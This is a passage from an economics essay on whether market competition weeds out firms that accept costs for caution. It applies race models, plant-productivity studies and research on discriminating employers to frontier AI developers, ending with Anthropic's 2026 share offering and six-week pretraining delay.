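Aggressive behaviour can also spread by imitation. Vega-Redondo (1997), in *The Evolution of Walrasian Behavior*, showed that imitation can drive output up to the competitive level, where the price equals the cost of producing one more unit. In the model, as the economist Burkhard Schipper summarizes it, identical firms copy the output of whichever firm did best in the previous round, though not every firm adjusts each round and firms sometimes choose a different output by mistake.

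In the example market, suppose that both firms make 4 units until one makes 5 by mistake. The price falls to $3, and the firm making 5 units earns $15 while its rival earns $12. The rival copies it, and each then earns only $10. Then one of them tries 6 units and earns $6 to the other's $5, so the other copies again. The price is now zero and neither earns anything. If one firm goes back to 5 units, it earns $5 instead of nothing, but its rival earns $6, so it copies the rival and returns to 6 units.

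Customers benefit from getting more of the product at a lower price. Alchian expected managers to imitate successful competitors, but here imitation leaves the firms with less profit than if they had not copied each other, without driving any of them out of business. AI developers that copied whichever company was ahead could likewise end up with faster release schedules, even if they would all have earned more with slower ones.

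Apesteguia, Huck and colleagues (2010) proved in *Imitation and the evolution of Walrasian behavior* that imitation no longer reliably leads firms to the competitive outcome if their costs differ even slightly. Every outcome in which all firms choose the same output then occurs some of the time in the long run. But in their experiments, the competitive outcome still predicted behaviour well. So imitation may push real firms towards aggressive competition more reliably than the theory implies.

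### Goals that change what rivals do

Schaffer's aggressive firm earns less than it could, unless its rival responds by producing less. If the rival knows that the firm will make 6 units no matter what, the rival's best choice is to make 3. The price is then $3, and the aggressive firm earns $18, more than the $16 it would earn in the ordinary equilibrium. The rival earns $9.

A firm can arrive at this result without planning it. Suppose its manager likes selling for its own sake and values each sale at $3 more than the price. The manager will make 6 units and the rival 3, and neither would choose differently given the other's output. But too strong a liking for selling lowers the firm's profit. If the manager values each sale at $9 more than the price, the firm makes 10 units, the rival makes 1, and the firm earns only $10.

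Heifetz, Shannon and Spiegel proved a very general version of this result in *What to maximize if you must* (2007). In almost every game, and for almost every kind of departure from maximizing one's own payoff, a player benefits from some degree of that departure. A process in which successful types become more common therefore does not eliminate such goals or produce a population of payoff maximizers. Payoff maximizers need not prevail even when players observe each other's goals imperfectly.

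When rivals are few, a firm's known restraint could raise or lower its profit, depending on how they respond. In the example market, if one firm is known to make only 2 units, its rival expands to 5, and the restrained firm earns $10 while the rival earns $25. Restraint can be profitable if rivals respond with restraint of their own. Suppose two firms with no costs set prices for similar products, and each sells 12 − 2p + r units, where p is its own price and r is its rival's. If both maximize profit, each charges $4 and earns $32. If one is known to insist on $4.25, the other's best price rises to about $4.06. The first firm then earns $32.14 and the other earns $33.01.

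Here the restrained firm earns more than it would have by charging $4, but its rival gains even more. If many pairs of firms played this game, restraint could spread, because a restrained firm that met a profit maximizer would earn more than a profit maximizer that met another. In a single market where both firms reinvest what they earn, the restrained firm would slowly fall behind. A cautious developer could therefore profit from its caution and still lose market share.

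### Rents and monopoly

Having few rivals also helps a cautious firm, because it usually means higher rents. In the market where the price is 12 − Q, two profit maximizers earn $16 each, but ten would earn only about $1.19 each. If a firm needs $1 to stay in business, it can give up $15 when there are two firms but only 19 cents when there are ten. The firm that makes only 2 units while its rival expands to 5 still earns $10. It easily avoids bankruptcy, although its share of sales drops from a half to two-sevenths.

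A monopolist has even more freedom. Leoni (2008), in *Monopolistic Trades, Accuracy of Beliefs and the Persistence of Long-Run Profit*, modelled a monopolist that pays for its future supplies out of retained earnings and may misjudge how likely costs or demand are to change. The worse its judgement, the lower its long-run profit, but that profit stays above zero unless its beliefs are extremely erratic. There is no competitor to take its place when it makes mistakes.

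This protection disappears if another firm enters with accurate beliefs. The monopolist's profit then shrinks to zero with probability 1 unless its beliefs become accurate too, and the firm with the most accurate beliefs takes over the market. Whether a firm can survive with inaccurate beliefs can therefore depend on whether it has competitors. Leoni simplifies by assuming that rivals can enter only at the start and never leave, and that firms differ only in their beliefs.

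A lack of competitors would protect an AI developer's willingness to pause for much the same reason that it protects a mistaken belief. If a monopolist delays its next model, its customers can't buy a better one elsewhere. A frontier developer already has capable rivals, so rents protect it only partly, if at all.

### Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman's race

If the first company to build a sufficiently powerful AI system gains an enormous advantage, today's rents matter less than the chance of winning. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013; journal version 2016) gives a simple model of such a race. Each of n teams has a capability, c, that is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and μ. Each team chooses a level of safety, s, from 0 for no precautions to 1 for complete safety. The team with the highest c − s builds the first AI. That team's project succeeds with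 probability s and otherwise causes a disaster.

A team's payoff is 1 if it succeeds, 0 if there is a disaster and 1 − e if another team succeeds, where e measures enmity. When e is 0, a team doesn't care who wins, and when e is 1, a rival's success is as bad for it as a disaster. A second parameter, μ, measures how much capability matters. If μ is large, a team gains little by skimping on safety, because differences in capability usually decide the race.

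Suppose first that no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. If all teams choose the same s, each has a 1/n chance of winning. A team that lowers its safety by a small amount ε raises its chance of winning by ε/μ, and each extra win is worth se more to it than a rival's win. But if it would have won anyway, it has added ε to the chance of disaster, which costs it ε/n on average. The gain and the cost balance when

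s = μ/(en)

or the team chooses complete safety if μ is at least en. With five teams, μ = 2 and e = 1, each team chooses a safety level of 0.4, so the chance of disaster is 60%.

If each team knows only its own capability, x, it chooses a safety level of x/(en − e + 1), up to a maximum of 1. More capable teams can take more precautions and still compete, so the danger comes from less capable teams.

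If every team's capability is public, the result depends on the gap, Δ, between the best team and the second-best. When the leader's safety is s, the second team can overtake only by cutting its own safety below s − Δ, which gives it a payoff of just under s − Δ. If it lets the leader win, it gets s(1 − e). It therefore has no reason to overtake if s is at most Δ/e, so the leader sets s to Δ/e, or chooses complete safety if Δ is larger than e. The race is most dangerous when the two teams are close, because the leader then takes almost no precautions.

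With μ = 2 and e = 1, the formulas give these chances of disaster:

| What each team knows | Two teams | Five teams |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 0% | 60% |
| Its own capability | 33% | 67% |
| Everyone's capability | 42% | 67% |

More teams usually mean more danger, except when teams know only their own capability and μ is high. In that case, a weak team is less likely to win when there are more teams. Less enmity always helps. If enmity (e) falls to 0.5, five teams that know nobody's capability face a 20% chance of disaster instead of 60%. Armstrong and colleagues were surprised that knowledge makes things worse, since one might expect better-informed teams to avoid needless risks.

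### Speed, safety and the number of firms

Capability is a matter of luck in that model. In *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026), firms instead divide scarce resources between speed and safety as they race to build artificial general intelligence (AGI). AGI means AI that can do a wide range of cognitive work at least as well as people. Spending on speed makes a firm more likely to build AGI first, while spending on safety slows it down but lowers the risk of "doom", a catastrophe that harms everyone.

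In the model, if more firms share the same total resources, the industry spends more on speed and less on safety. AGI then arrives sooner and is more likely to cause a catastrophe. A firm can expect to gain from achieving AGI only if the number of firms is below a critical level. Above that level, firms keep racing even though achieving AGI has a negative expected value.

An invented example shows how this can be rational. Suppose the first firm to build AGI gains 100 if all goes well, but every firm loses 150 in a catastrophe, including any that have left the race. If AGI has a 50% chance of causing a catastrophe, the firm that builds it can expect 50 − 75 = −25. A firm with no rivals would stop, because not building AGI would leave it with zero.

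Now suppose four equal firms are racing, and the others will build AGI just as dangerously if one drops out. A firm that leaves still faces the catastrophe and expects to lose 75. A firm that stays has a one-in-four chance of being first, worth 12.5 on average, so it expects to lose only 62.5. Each firm therefore stays in, although all four would be better off if nobody built AGI. With these payoffs, building it becomes a bad bet once the chance of catastrophe exceeds 40%. If that chance rises with the number of firms, the critical market size is the number at which it crosses 40%.

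UChicago Harris (2026), the policy school where two of the researchers work, quotes Wioletta Dziuda as saying that firms would still race "because other firms are racing." The researchers think this may help explain why some heads of AI companies call for regulation while investing billions in development. Rules that bind every firm would let each one spend more on safety without falling behind.

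The number of firms also changes the effect of giving each of them more resources. Extra resources always make AGI arrive sooner. Below the critical market size, they also make a catastrophe less likely because firms use some of them for safety, but above that size they make one more likely. Limits on computing power could therefore make a catastrophe more likely in an industry with few firms.

In the model, however, a firm that can convincingly promise to move slowly and spend more on safety gives its competitors a reason to slow down too, which can leave all of them better off. But the firm can benefit from a lower risk of catastrophe and still be less likely to win. As in the pricing example, its rivals may gain more from its restraint than it does.

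Models differ on whether more rivals make a race more dangerous. *Competitive development of dangerous technologies* (Polborn, 2025) assumes that the risk of catastrophe depends entirely on the least restrained player. A player that accepts fewer restrictions develops stronger technology, which gives it a better chance of winning the prize. Being more careful than the rest lowers a player's chance of winning without making anyone safer, so in equilibrium all players match the most reckless one.

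In Polborn's model, two is the worst number of rivals if every player fears catastrophe more than it values winning. With more players, a player that slightly loosens its restrictions is less likely to change who wins. Merging AI companies might therefore reduce the danger in the 2026 model but increase it in Polborn's. None of these models uses data from AI companies to show which assumptions are closer to the truth.

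### Lowering safety or losing the race

Like the prisoner's dilemma, these models describe what firms choose in equilibrium rather than a market that removes cautious firms. When no team in Armstrong and colleagues' model knows its own or its rivals' capability, all the teams choose the same level of safety, so there is no unusually cautious team to remove. The same is true of Polborn's players. This is adaptation rather than selection, and in AI it would appear as developers weakening their safety policies.

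The models can still help estimate what happens to a developer that refuses to adapt. In the race between five teams that each choose a safety level of 0.4, a team that switched to complete safety while the other four didn't change would win only if its capability exceeded everyone else's by more than 0.6. Its chance of winning would fall from 20% to about 3%. The chance of disaster would fall only from 60% to 58%, because one of the other teams would almost always win.

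That developer loses badly, but it stays in the race until the end and could still persuade others to slow down or alert a government to a danger while it does. The model leaves out any loss of money, staff or customers that might remove it sooner.

### How much does being first pay?

Armstrong and colleagues assume a single winner, whose safety level alone determines whether there is a disaster. The Chicago model also assumes that being first is enormously valuable. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) uses a different method, based on the timing of investments, and likewise finds that firms can rush ahead even when they expect to end up worse off by doing so. It too assumes that the winner takes almost the entire prize. If the runner-up can also build a good business, a developer has less to lose by slowing down.

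In *AI Safety and Competition*, Choi, Jeon and Menicucci (2026) model two firms that can release a product early or test it for longer, and can withdraw it if it turns out to be unsafe. The first to release gets a larger share of the market, but not all of it. Competition can push both firms to release too soon, especially if the first-mover advantage is large. It can also make a firm wait for its rival to go first, because the rival's experience may reveal flaws that their similar technologies share. A firm can therefore be cautious for selfish reasons, and sometimes firms wait longer than would be best for them jointly.

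In the model in *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026), a firm that stops development keeps earning from the technology it already has, although a rival that continues can reduce those profits. Further development might cause a disaster that destroys both firms' profits forever. A firm that expects its rival's technology to stay where it is will continue as long as the percentage gain in profit exceeds the risk of disaster. For example, it would accept a 1% risk to raise its future profits by 2%, but not by 0.5%.

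If each firm can see immediately when the other stops, both eventually stop, unless the gains from further development always exceed the risk. They go at least as far as a monopolist would, but no further than a firm that assumed its rival would never advance again. If they learn of each other's decisions only after a long delay, they may race until disaster strikes. So a firm that could stop and keep its business may still continue if it can't tell whether its rival has stopped.

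Economists don't yet know how long an early lead in AGI would last. One view in a RAND report is that rivals can invest and imitate, so the lead would erode over time, as leads in other technologies have. The other is that AGI may be different enough for the leader's advantage to become permanent. A developer that pauses can lose one race, keep its existing business and compete again if leads erode. But if the leader's advantage is permanent, losing once could end the developer's influence on how AI develops, even if it never goes bankrupt.

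## How strongly does competition select among firms in ordinary industries?

Economists have decades of records on bakeries, banks and concrete plants, though not on AI developers. The records show how quickly competition removes less profitable firms, and whether practices that cost a firm money disappear too.

### Efficient and inefficient plants side by side

If competition removed inefficient firms quickly, the plants left in an industry would be about equally productive. Economists often measure this with total factor productivity, the output a plant gets from a given combination of labour, equipment and materials. Chad Syverson ranked American factories within narrowly defined industries, such as saw blade manufacturing. On average, the plant at the 90th percentile made 1.92 times as much from the same inputs as the plant at the 10th percentile. Syverson (2012) notes that the gaps are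 even wider in some other sectors and countries.

The gaps also close slowly. Studies that follow individual plants typically find that 60% to 80% of a plant's lead or lag in one year is still there the next. At the 80% rate, about half remains after three years.

Most of these studies measure output by sales revenue, which mixes efficiency with price. This is one reason a plant that looks unproductive can stay open. Suppose two bakeries use the same inputs. One bakes 120 loaves and sells them at $1.00 each, while the other bakes 100 and sells them at $1.20 each. Both take in $120, so they look equally productive, although the first is more efficient and the second has customers who will pay more.

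Foster, Haltiwanger and Syverson (2008), in *Reallocation, Firm Turnover, and Efficiency*, separated the effects of efficiency and demand by studying American plants that made simple products, such as white bread, ready-mixed concrete and cardboard boxes. Census records for these plants give quantities as well as sales. Efficient plants tended to charge less, so revenue figures understated their advantage. Physical efficiency and strong demand each made a plant less likely to close, and demand had the larger effect. Earlier studies had understated both effects.

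Whether a firm closes therefore depends on its profitability, and efficiency is only one source of profit. An AI developer that wastes computing power could outlast a more efficient rival if customers preferred its models, and the revenue from those customers could also fund a good deal of caution.

### Do better firms grow faster?

Selection doesn't require closures if better firms take market share from worse ones. Fontanelli (2023), in *Theories of market selection*, sorts economists' models of this process into three families. In the first, rational firms forecast their profits, and those too unproductive to cover their fixed costs close or never open. Models inspired by the economist Herbert Simon have firms grow by random shocks, so some become very large without being any better than the rest. The third family is evolutionary. Its firms have limited foresight and compete for customers,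 and most of the models use some version of the replicator equation:

change in sᵢ = A × sᵢ × (fᵢ − f̄)

Here sᵢ is firm i's market share, fᵢ is its fitness (for example, its productivity), f̄ is the industry's average fitness, and A is the strength of selection. If A is 1 per year, a firm that has 20% of the market and is 5% more productive than average gains one percentage point of market share in a year. If A is 0.1, the same firm gains a tenth of a point.

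Much of the evidence Fontanelli cites suggests selection is weak. Economists can divide an industry's productivity growth between selection and adaptation, much as the Price equation does for caution. Several studies that did this attributed most of the growth to firms' own learning. Suppose two plants each have half the market, and one makes 100 units per worker while the other makes 120. If the better plant's share rises to 60%, average output per worker rises only from 110 to 112. If both plants instead learn to make 10 more units per worker, the average rises to 120.

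Selection is stronger in some industries. Foster, Haltiwanger and C. J. Krizan found that nearly all the growth in output per worker in American retailing in the 1990s came from new stores replacing less productive ones. Many of the new stores belonged to existing national chains.

The three families also disagree about how to interpret an industry with few firms. In the rational models, high fixed costs keep firms out and so weaken competition. In the other two, success makes further success more likely, and fierce competition leaves only a few large firms. The small number of frontier developers could therefore be a sign of weak competition or a result of strong competition.

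Differences in profitability can last for decades. Mundt, Alfarano and Milaković (2020), in *Survival and the ergodicity of corporate profitability*, measured profitability as operating income divided by total assets for 5,266 listed American companies outside banking between 1980 and 2012. Profitability varied widely between companies for more than twenty years after they entered the sample. Among the shorter-lived companies, large or highly productive ones tended to be more profitable.

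The 498 companies that lasted all 33 years were much more alike. Their median profitability was about 9.5% a year, and size and productivity no longer made much difference to it. Mundt and colleagues compared how each company's profitability varied over time with how profitability varied across all the survivors in a single year. They found no reliable difference between the two for all but 34 companies. The survivors made up less than a tenth of the sample but held 72% of its assets on average.

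This supports part of Friedman's claim, since it suggests that long-lived companies end up performing alike. But this convergence took about 25 years, and even if all companies earn 9.5%, each might be able to earn more. Persistent losses did not always end in closure either. Comprehensive Care and Intelligent Systems both lasted from 1980 to 2012 with negative median profitability, and Comprehensive Care did not file for bankruptcy until 2020.

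Mundt and colleagues cite an earlier finding that the vast majority of listed companies that disappear do so through a change of ownership, and only about 8% through bankruptcy or liquidation.

### Employers who paid to discriminate

Some firms are less profitable because their owners want something other than profit. In *The Economics of Discrimination* (1957), the economist Gary Becker analysed employers who dislike hiring women and so employ men at higher wages, even when women would do the job equally well. He predicted that competition would eventually drive such employers out. A developer that pauses for safety has entirely different motives, but its owner also gives up profit for another aim.

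According to *Market Forces and Sex Discrimination* (Hellerstein, Neumark and Troske, 1998), Becker attached conditions to this prediction that later writers often dropped. If competition is perfect, there must be enough potential employers who don't discriminate. If it is imperfect but new firms can enter, one such employer may be enough, as long as firms don't become less efficient as they grow. If no new firms can enter, discrimination may still disappear through takeovers, because a company earns more under an owner who doesn't discriminate.

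Whether an owner will sell to a profit-maximizing buyer depends on what the owner wants. Suppose a company would be worth $100 million to such a buyer. An owner who dislikes working with women earns less than the buyer would and can avoid that work by selling, so $100 million is an attractive offer. An owner who instead enjoys giving jobs to men would lose that enjoyment by selling, and so would want more than $100 million. Becker recognized that takeovers would not end this second kind of favouritism, though competition for customers still might. A founder who values running a cautious AI company is more like the second owner, and may refuse a price that would satisfy someone who cared only about money.

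### What happened when competition increased

The deregulation of American banks let economists test Becker's prediction. Until the 1970s, only twelve states let banks open branches freely throughout the state. The others lifted their restrictions at different times over the next 25 years, which exposed their banks to more competition. In *The Division of Spoils*, Black and Strahan (2001) measured how bank workers' pay changed relative to that of other workers in the same state, then compared this with the relative change in states that had not yet deregulated. Men's wages in banking fell by about 12% after deregulation, but women's fell by only 3%.

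*Investigating the link between competition and discrimination* (Black 1999), an earlier summary of the research, reported that women's share of managerial jobs in banking also rose by about 4 percentage points. Banking's share of employment didn't fall significantly, so a drop in demand for bank workers is unlikely to explain the results. The results suggest that protected banks had been sharing their rents mostly with male employees.

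The wage data come from household surveys, which don't follow individual banks, so the results don't show how the change came about. Some banks that favoured men may have closed or been sold to other banks, while others may have kept their owners and changed how they paid people. The pay gap also doesn't prove that bank owners had a taste for discrimination. Coskun, Gartner and Taskin (2025), in *Rent Sharing and the Gender Bargaining Gap*, also find that men gain more from rent-sharing in finance, but relate this to bargaining. If men bargained harder for a share of the rents, competition could narrow the gap by shrinking the rents, without changing any owner's preferences.

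Black and Brainerd studied how import competition affected the pay gap between men and women in American manufacturing, after accounting for education, age and race. They compared concentrated industries, where the four largest firms made at least 40% of sales in 1977, with industries that were already competitive. Between 1977 and 1994, a 10-percentage-point rise in imports' share of the market narrowed the gap by about 6.6% more in the concentrated industries. As in banking, more competition went with more equal pay, but this study has a similar limitation, because it did not follow individual firms to see whether they changed or disappeared.

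Hellerstein and colleagues looked for selection more directly by linking census records of workers to 3,089 factories and examining the factories' profits in 1989. Among the quarter of factories with the largest shares of their industry's sales, those with 10 percentage points more women in their workforce tended to have profit rates 1.6 points higher, compared with an average of about 27%. The other factories showed no clear relationship. This fits Becker's view that employers can keep discriminating where competition is weak.

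If selection worked quickly, the large factories that employed few women should have grown more slowly or changed owners more often. Hellerstein and colleagues found little sign of either over five years. A factory whose profit rate is 25% instead of 27% can still pay its bills and buy new machines. Five years may also be too short to detect a slow effect.

### Did discriminating employers close?

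Two studies that followed employers for longer did find that discriminators closed sooner. *Competition and Gender Prejudice* (Weber and Zulehner, 2009) found that Austrian start-ups with the lowest proportions of women for their industry closed about 18 months sooner than those with a typical proportion. Start-ups with unusually high proportions of women lasted no longer than typical ones. Selection removed some of the highly discriminatory firms, but those that survived hired more women over time.

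*Are Firms That Discriminate More Likely to Go Out of Business?* (Pager, 2016) used a direct measure of racial discrimination. In 2004, teams of one white, one Latino and one black man used equivalent invented CVs to apply for jobs at 170 New York businesses. Pager found 139 of the businesses in a commercial database and checked which were still operating in 2010. Of those that had discriminated against the black applicant, 36% had gone out of business, compared with 17% of the others. The difference remained after adjusting for size, sales and industry.

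But only 33 of these businesses had discriminated, and about 12 of them closed. About six would have closed at the other businesses' rate, so the result depends on roughly six extra closures. The 2008 financial crisis also happened during the period and may have made selection unusually harsh. Pager points out that employers who discriminate may also make other bad decisions, perhaps because they rely on gut feeling. If so, those other decisions could have closed their businesses even if the discrimination itself cost little.

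This doubt matters for AI because a willingness to pause need not go with bad management. A developer might be careful about both safety and money, so that its caution put it at a disadvantage while its financial discipline helped it survive. Comparing cautious and incautious companies would then measure the combined effect and could understate the disadvantage of caution.

Competition has not eliminated discrimination even at large companies. In a more recent experiment, Patrick Kline, Evan Rose and Christopher Walters found 23 large American employers that discriminated against Black applicants. The most discriminatory fifth of companies in the experiment accounted for nearly half of the employer responses that Black applicants lost to discrimination. Changes in the law and in public attitudes have probably reduced discrimination too, so a long-term decline cannot be credited to competition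 alone.

### When the harm falls on outsiders

In Becker's model, employers who discriminate lose money by doing so, so competition works against discrimination. But competition can also encourage harm when causing it saves a firm money, and the problem with a dangerous AI model is closer to this second case.

*Does Competition Destroy Ethical Behavior?* (Shleifer, 2004) argues that competition helps explain conduct that people often blame on greed. Its cases are child labour, bribery, high executive pay, manipulated earnings and the commercial activities of universities. For example, a firm that employs children at low wages can cut its prices. A rival must then accept lower profits, hire children too or leave the market. Falling profits can also make owners less willing to pay for good conduct, because people tend to spend more on ethics when they are richer.

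Shleifer was optimistic about the long run because competition makes societies richer, and richer societies are more willing to pay for ethical conduct, partly through laws that bind every firm. This may describe the history of child labour well, but it is less reassuring when a single product could do irreversible damage, because the harm would come long before the growth in wealth.

Mathias Dewatripont and Jean Tirole (2024) show in *The Morality of Markets* that intense competition need not lower the standards of suppliers who care about the consequences of their actions. Suppose a shortcut saves a supplier $2 on each unit, and the supplier minds the resulting harm as much as losing $3. With 1,000 customers, the supplier weighs $2,000 in savings against harm it counts as $3,000. If new rivals leave it with 100 customers, it weighs $200 against $300 and still rejects the shortcut. The shortcut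 would also let it charge a little less, but if its price is already the best one for the supplier, a small change in price adds almost nothing to the $2 saving.

This holds only while the supplier remains profitable. Suppose a unit costs $10 to make properly and $8 with the shortcut. If competition pushes the price down to $9, the ethical supplier loses $1 on every sale and has to take the shortcut, find a subsidy or leave the market. Dewatripont and Tirole find that intense competition can lower the standards of the most ethical suppliers and of non-profit organizations. The strength of competition therefore matters most to developers that are much more cautious than their rivals.

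A pause also differs from a shortcut because it stops all sales. If rivals offer something similar, many customers switch to them, so the developer loses the revenue but prevents much less harm than a monopolist would by pausing. More rivals can therefore weaken a developer's reasons for pausing even if it cares just as much about the consequences.

Customers sometimes want the harmful conduct. Car owners in New York State had to get their vehicles' emissions tested, usually at private garages, and an owner benefits from a pass even if the car pollutes the air other people breathe. In *Customer-Driven Misconduct*, Victor Bennett, Lamar Pierce and colleagues (2013) studied 28 million tests at more than 11,000 of these garages. Garages with more competitors nearby passed cars at considerably higher rates and were more likely to lose customers whose cars they failed.

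Limits on test prices made it harder for garages to compete on price, and Bennett and colleagues think competition is especially likely to corrupt firms in such cases. New garages also used lenient testing to get established. The study did not show that strict garages closed, but they could lose business to lenient ones even if no garage changed its standards. An AI developer faces a similar problem if customers prefer models that refuse fewer dangerous requests, although it can compete on price more freely than the garages could.

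### What do these findings mean for AI?

The evidence suggests selection among ordinary firms usually takes years or decades. If the businesses in Pager's study had kept closing at the observed rates, the ratio of discriminating to other businesses would have halved about every 16 years. This estimate assumes that no businesses opened or changed their behaviour, and it uses closure rates from a period that included a deep recession.

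Selection could work faster in frontier AI, because growth rates can differ much more in a young industry. Capital needs are an even bigger reason. A saw blade factory with outdated machines can keep selling blades for years if its sales cover wages and materials. A frontier developer that can't pay for its next model falls behind sooner. But if it kept selling older models, it would count as a survivor in a study that tracked only closures.

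Selection is also less predictable among frontier developers because there are so few of them. Among a thousand firms, a slightly higher failure rate will reliably show up in the totals. But a single company with the failure rate of Pager's discriminating employers would still have a 64% chance of lasting six years. One cautious developer's failure or success would therefore be weak evidence about whether caution is fatal or safe.

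Selection also depends on whether a cost is steady or occasional. An employer who insists on hiring men continually pays extra in wages, yet Hellerstein and colleagues found that even this steady cost had no clear effect on growth over five years. Selection against firms willing to pause should usually be weaker still, since they bear most of the cost only when they pause. But a long pause could cost far more than years of discrimination, and none of these studies measures the effect of losing so much revenue at once.

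Judging by the record of listed companies, a cautious developer that loses its independence is much more likely to be sold than to go bankrupt, unless something such as ownership by a foundation prevents a sale. Its models, staff and customers could then stay together under a buyer that does not intend to pause.

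## What has happened to AI developers that held back?

AI companies have a much shorter record than bakeries or banks, but a few have delayed or restricted their models for safety reasons. If the selection argument is right, those companies should have found it harder to keep customers, raise money and stay at the frontier. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, is the most useful case because it has held back several times and recently opened its accounts to investors. But there is no less cautious developer that is otherwise the same as Anthropic, so most of what has happened to the company has more than one explanation.

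### A prospectus that warned of delays

On 26 October 2026, Anthropic filed the document that an American company needs before it can sell shares to the public. The *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes Anthropic as a public benefit corporation. Its directors must balance shareholders' financial interests against the interests of other people the company affects and its stated purpose of developing AI responsibly for humanity's long-term benefit. Anyone who bought the shares was therefore investing in a company that could lawfully put other aims ahead of profit.

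According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says Model-Theft Safeguards Delayed Frontier Training by More Than a Month* (2026), Anthropic disclosed in its prospectus that it had delayed pretraining a new frontier model to better protect the model's weights from theft. Pretraining is the first main stage of training, and the weights are the numbers a model learns, so a thief who copies them has the model. Anthropic also warned that safety measures could slow its progress relative to competitors and affect its revenue growth.

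Investors bought the shares anyway. Anthropic raised $81 billion by selling them at $83 each, and they opened 34% above that price when trading began on 19 November. The capital-market version of Friedman's argument predicts that investors will avoid a firm that gives up profit, but here they paid more than the firm had asked.

Investors may not have expected Anthropic to give up much, however. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, concluded from a close reading that the company would not slow frontier AI development on its own. Its central plan was to use AI to build better AI, and it told investors that it would lose to its rivals if it failed to do so. Mowshowitz thought it was playing down its willingness to make sacrifices for safety. If investors read the document the same way, the offering shows that they will fund a developer that sometimes delays a model, but not that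 they would fund one that might stop for a year.

Anthropic was also in an unusually strong financial position. By Mowshowitz's count, it had raised $141 billion before the offering and still had $131 billion, so it could easily afford a delayed model. But it had also committed to spending roughly $800 billion on computing power, about six times its cash, and could not afford to lose most of its sales for long.

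### The delay announced on 30 November

Eleven days after the shares began trading, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) reproduces the passage. Anthropic mainly wanted to improve the security of its weights and the model's alignment, meaning how reliably it behaves as intended. Amodei wrote that no incident had prompted the decision. He called six weeks "very substantial" because the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

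Johnson (2026), in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*, quotes Amodei on two other "costly delays". Anthropic had paused the general release of new frontier models until it improved its filters against misuse, and had limited its own staff's use of one model while it strengthened its controls. Amodei said the training delay could last longer if the company was not satisfied by January. During the delay, Anthropic could keep selling the models it had already released.

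Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* that the shares rose by roughly 7% when the market opened that morning. A share price responds only to what investors did not already expect, so the rise does not show that investors reward caution. Suppose they had expected a three-month delay that would reduce the company's value by 6%, then learned that it would last six weeks and reduce the value by only 3%. The shares would rise by about 3%, even though every investor thought the delay was bad for profits.

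This may be the delay described in the prospectus, in which case investors already knew about it. Both delays involved pretraining a new model and protecting its weights, and their stated lengths, six weeks and more than a month, are compatible. But a delay that began in November could not have lasted a month by the time trading started, so if Anthropic meant that the wait was already over, the prospectus must describe an earlier delay. The prospectus's use of the past tense doesn't show that the wait was over, since Amodei also wrote that the company had "delayed" training when the delay still had weeks to run.

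An earlier delay is plausible. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes a drive in April that put security ahead of other work and moved some researchers out of pretraining, though it does not mention postponing a training run. If the two delays are the same, investors knew the main fact before 30 November, and if not, they at least knew that Anthropic sometimes delayed training runs.

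Other news could also have moved the price. Over the preceding weekend, AI insiders had passed on rumours that Anthropic had made a breakthrough in using AI to defeat encryption. Nolan notes that the company had not confirmed the rumours and that some experts thought them overblown, but investors who believed them might have paid more for a company with such a powerful model. Other investors might have feared a serious accident and been relieved to hear that there hadn't been one. The 7% figure also reflects only the opening price, and the shares had been trading for less than two weeks.

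The rise suggests that investors did not expect the delay to do great damage. Anthropic's revenue had grown by 45% in the third quarter. If its whole business had stopped growing for six weeks and then resumed at that rate, it would have ended up about 16% smaller than without the pause. If the delay had surprised investors and made them expect a loss of that size, other news would have had to raise the share price by about 27% for the shares to end up 7% higher.

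They may have been calm partly because the delay did Anthropic little harm. In Lifland (2026), *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, used its model to estimate that the delay set back the arrival of dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, because research continues in the meantime. Lifland thinks this is a slight underestimate. A commenter on StanislavKrym's post wondered whether Anthropic had just finished pretraining one set of models and would have spent the next few weeks on later stages of training anyway.

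Some of Anthropic's other measures probably slowed it more than the delay did. Nolan reports that the company had moved dozens of technical staff to safety and security work indefinitely, mainly from the teams that build and run its models, and was moving more than 100 others. Those people can't improve the next model's capabilities while they do this work. But if the delay set Anthropic back by only a few days, the company's survival is almost no evidence of whether a developer could survive a long pause.

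### Does caution attract staff and customers?

Amodei argues that caution can also bring a company advantages. He describes a "race to the top", in which developers compete on safety and copy each other's good practices. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), he says that when someone accepts a job at Anthropic because of a particular safety practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down why. He says those companies take much more interest in the practice after a few candidates have done so, and that customers sometimes have a similar effect.

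If Amodei is right, caution brings better staff and more sales, which partly offset its commercial disadvantages. That would weaken the selection argument's fifth premise. Imitation would also make other developers more cautious. Amodei does not claim that these effects cancel out competitive pressure, and he accepts that a race to the bottom is "very real".

The evidence for the hiring effect is mostly Dario Amodei's own account. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, likes the idea but points out that people who want to work at Anthropic have a reason to praise whatever it values, which could mislead rivals about how much the practice matters to candidates. Better evidence would be people turning down higher pay elsewhere to work for a more cautious developer.

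Departures don't settle the question either. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) lists OpenAI's head of ethics, its head of safety systems and two other people with safety backgrounds among those who had recently left. They could have left for many reasons, so their departures don't show that a developer loses such people by being less cautious. Several prominent safety researchers also broke with Anthropic in 2026, according to Nolan. A company that attracts people by promising caution can disappoint them by falling short of that promise, a risk that a company with no such reputation doesn't face.

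The claim about customers has a little more outside support. In April 2026, Anthropic withheld its Mythos model from general release and gave access to a controlled group of industry partners. One outside specialist told Fortune (2026) that the approach "plays really well with the chief security officers of the world" and could strengthen the company's standing with business customers. Richard Whaling of Charlemagne Labs, a cybersecurity start-up, shared Anthropic's concerns about misuse but suspected it also had other motives. For example, if a model is very expensive to run, selling it to a few large customers may be the most profitable choice anyway.

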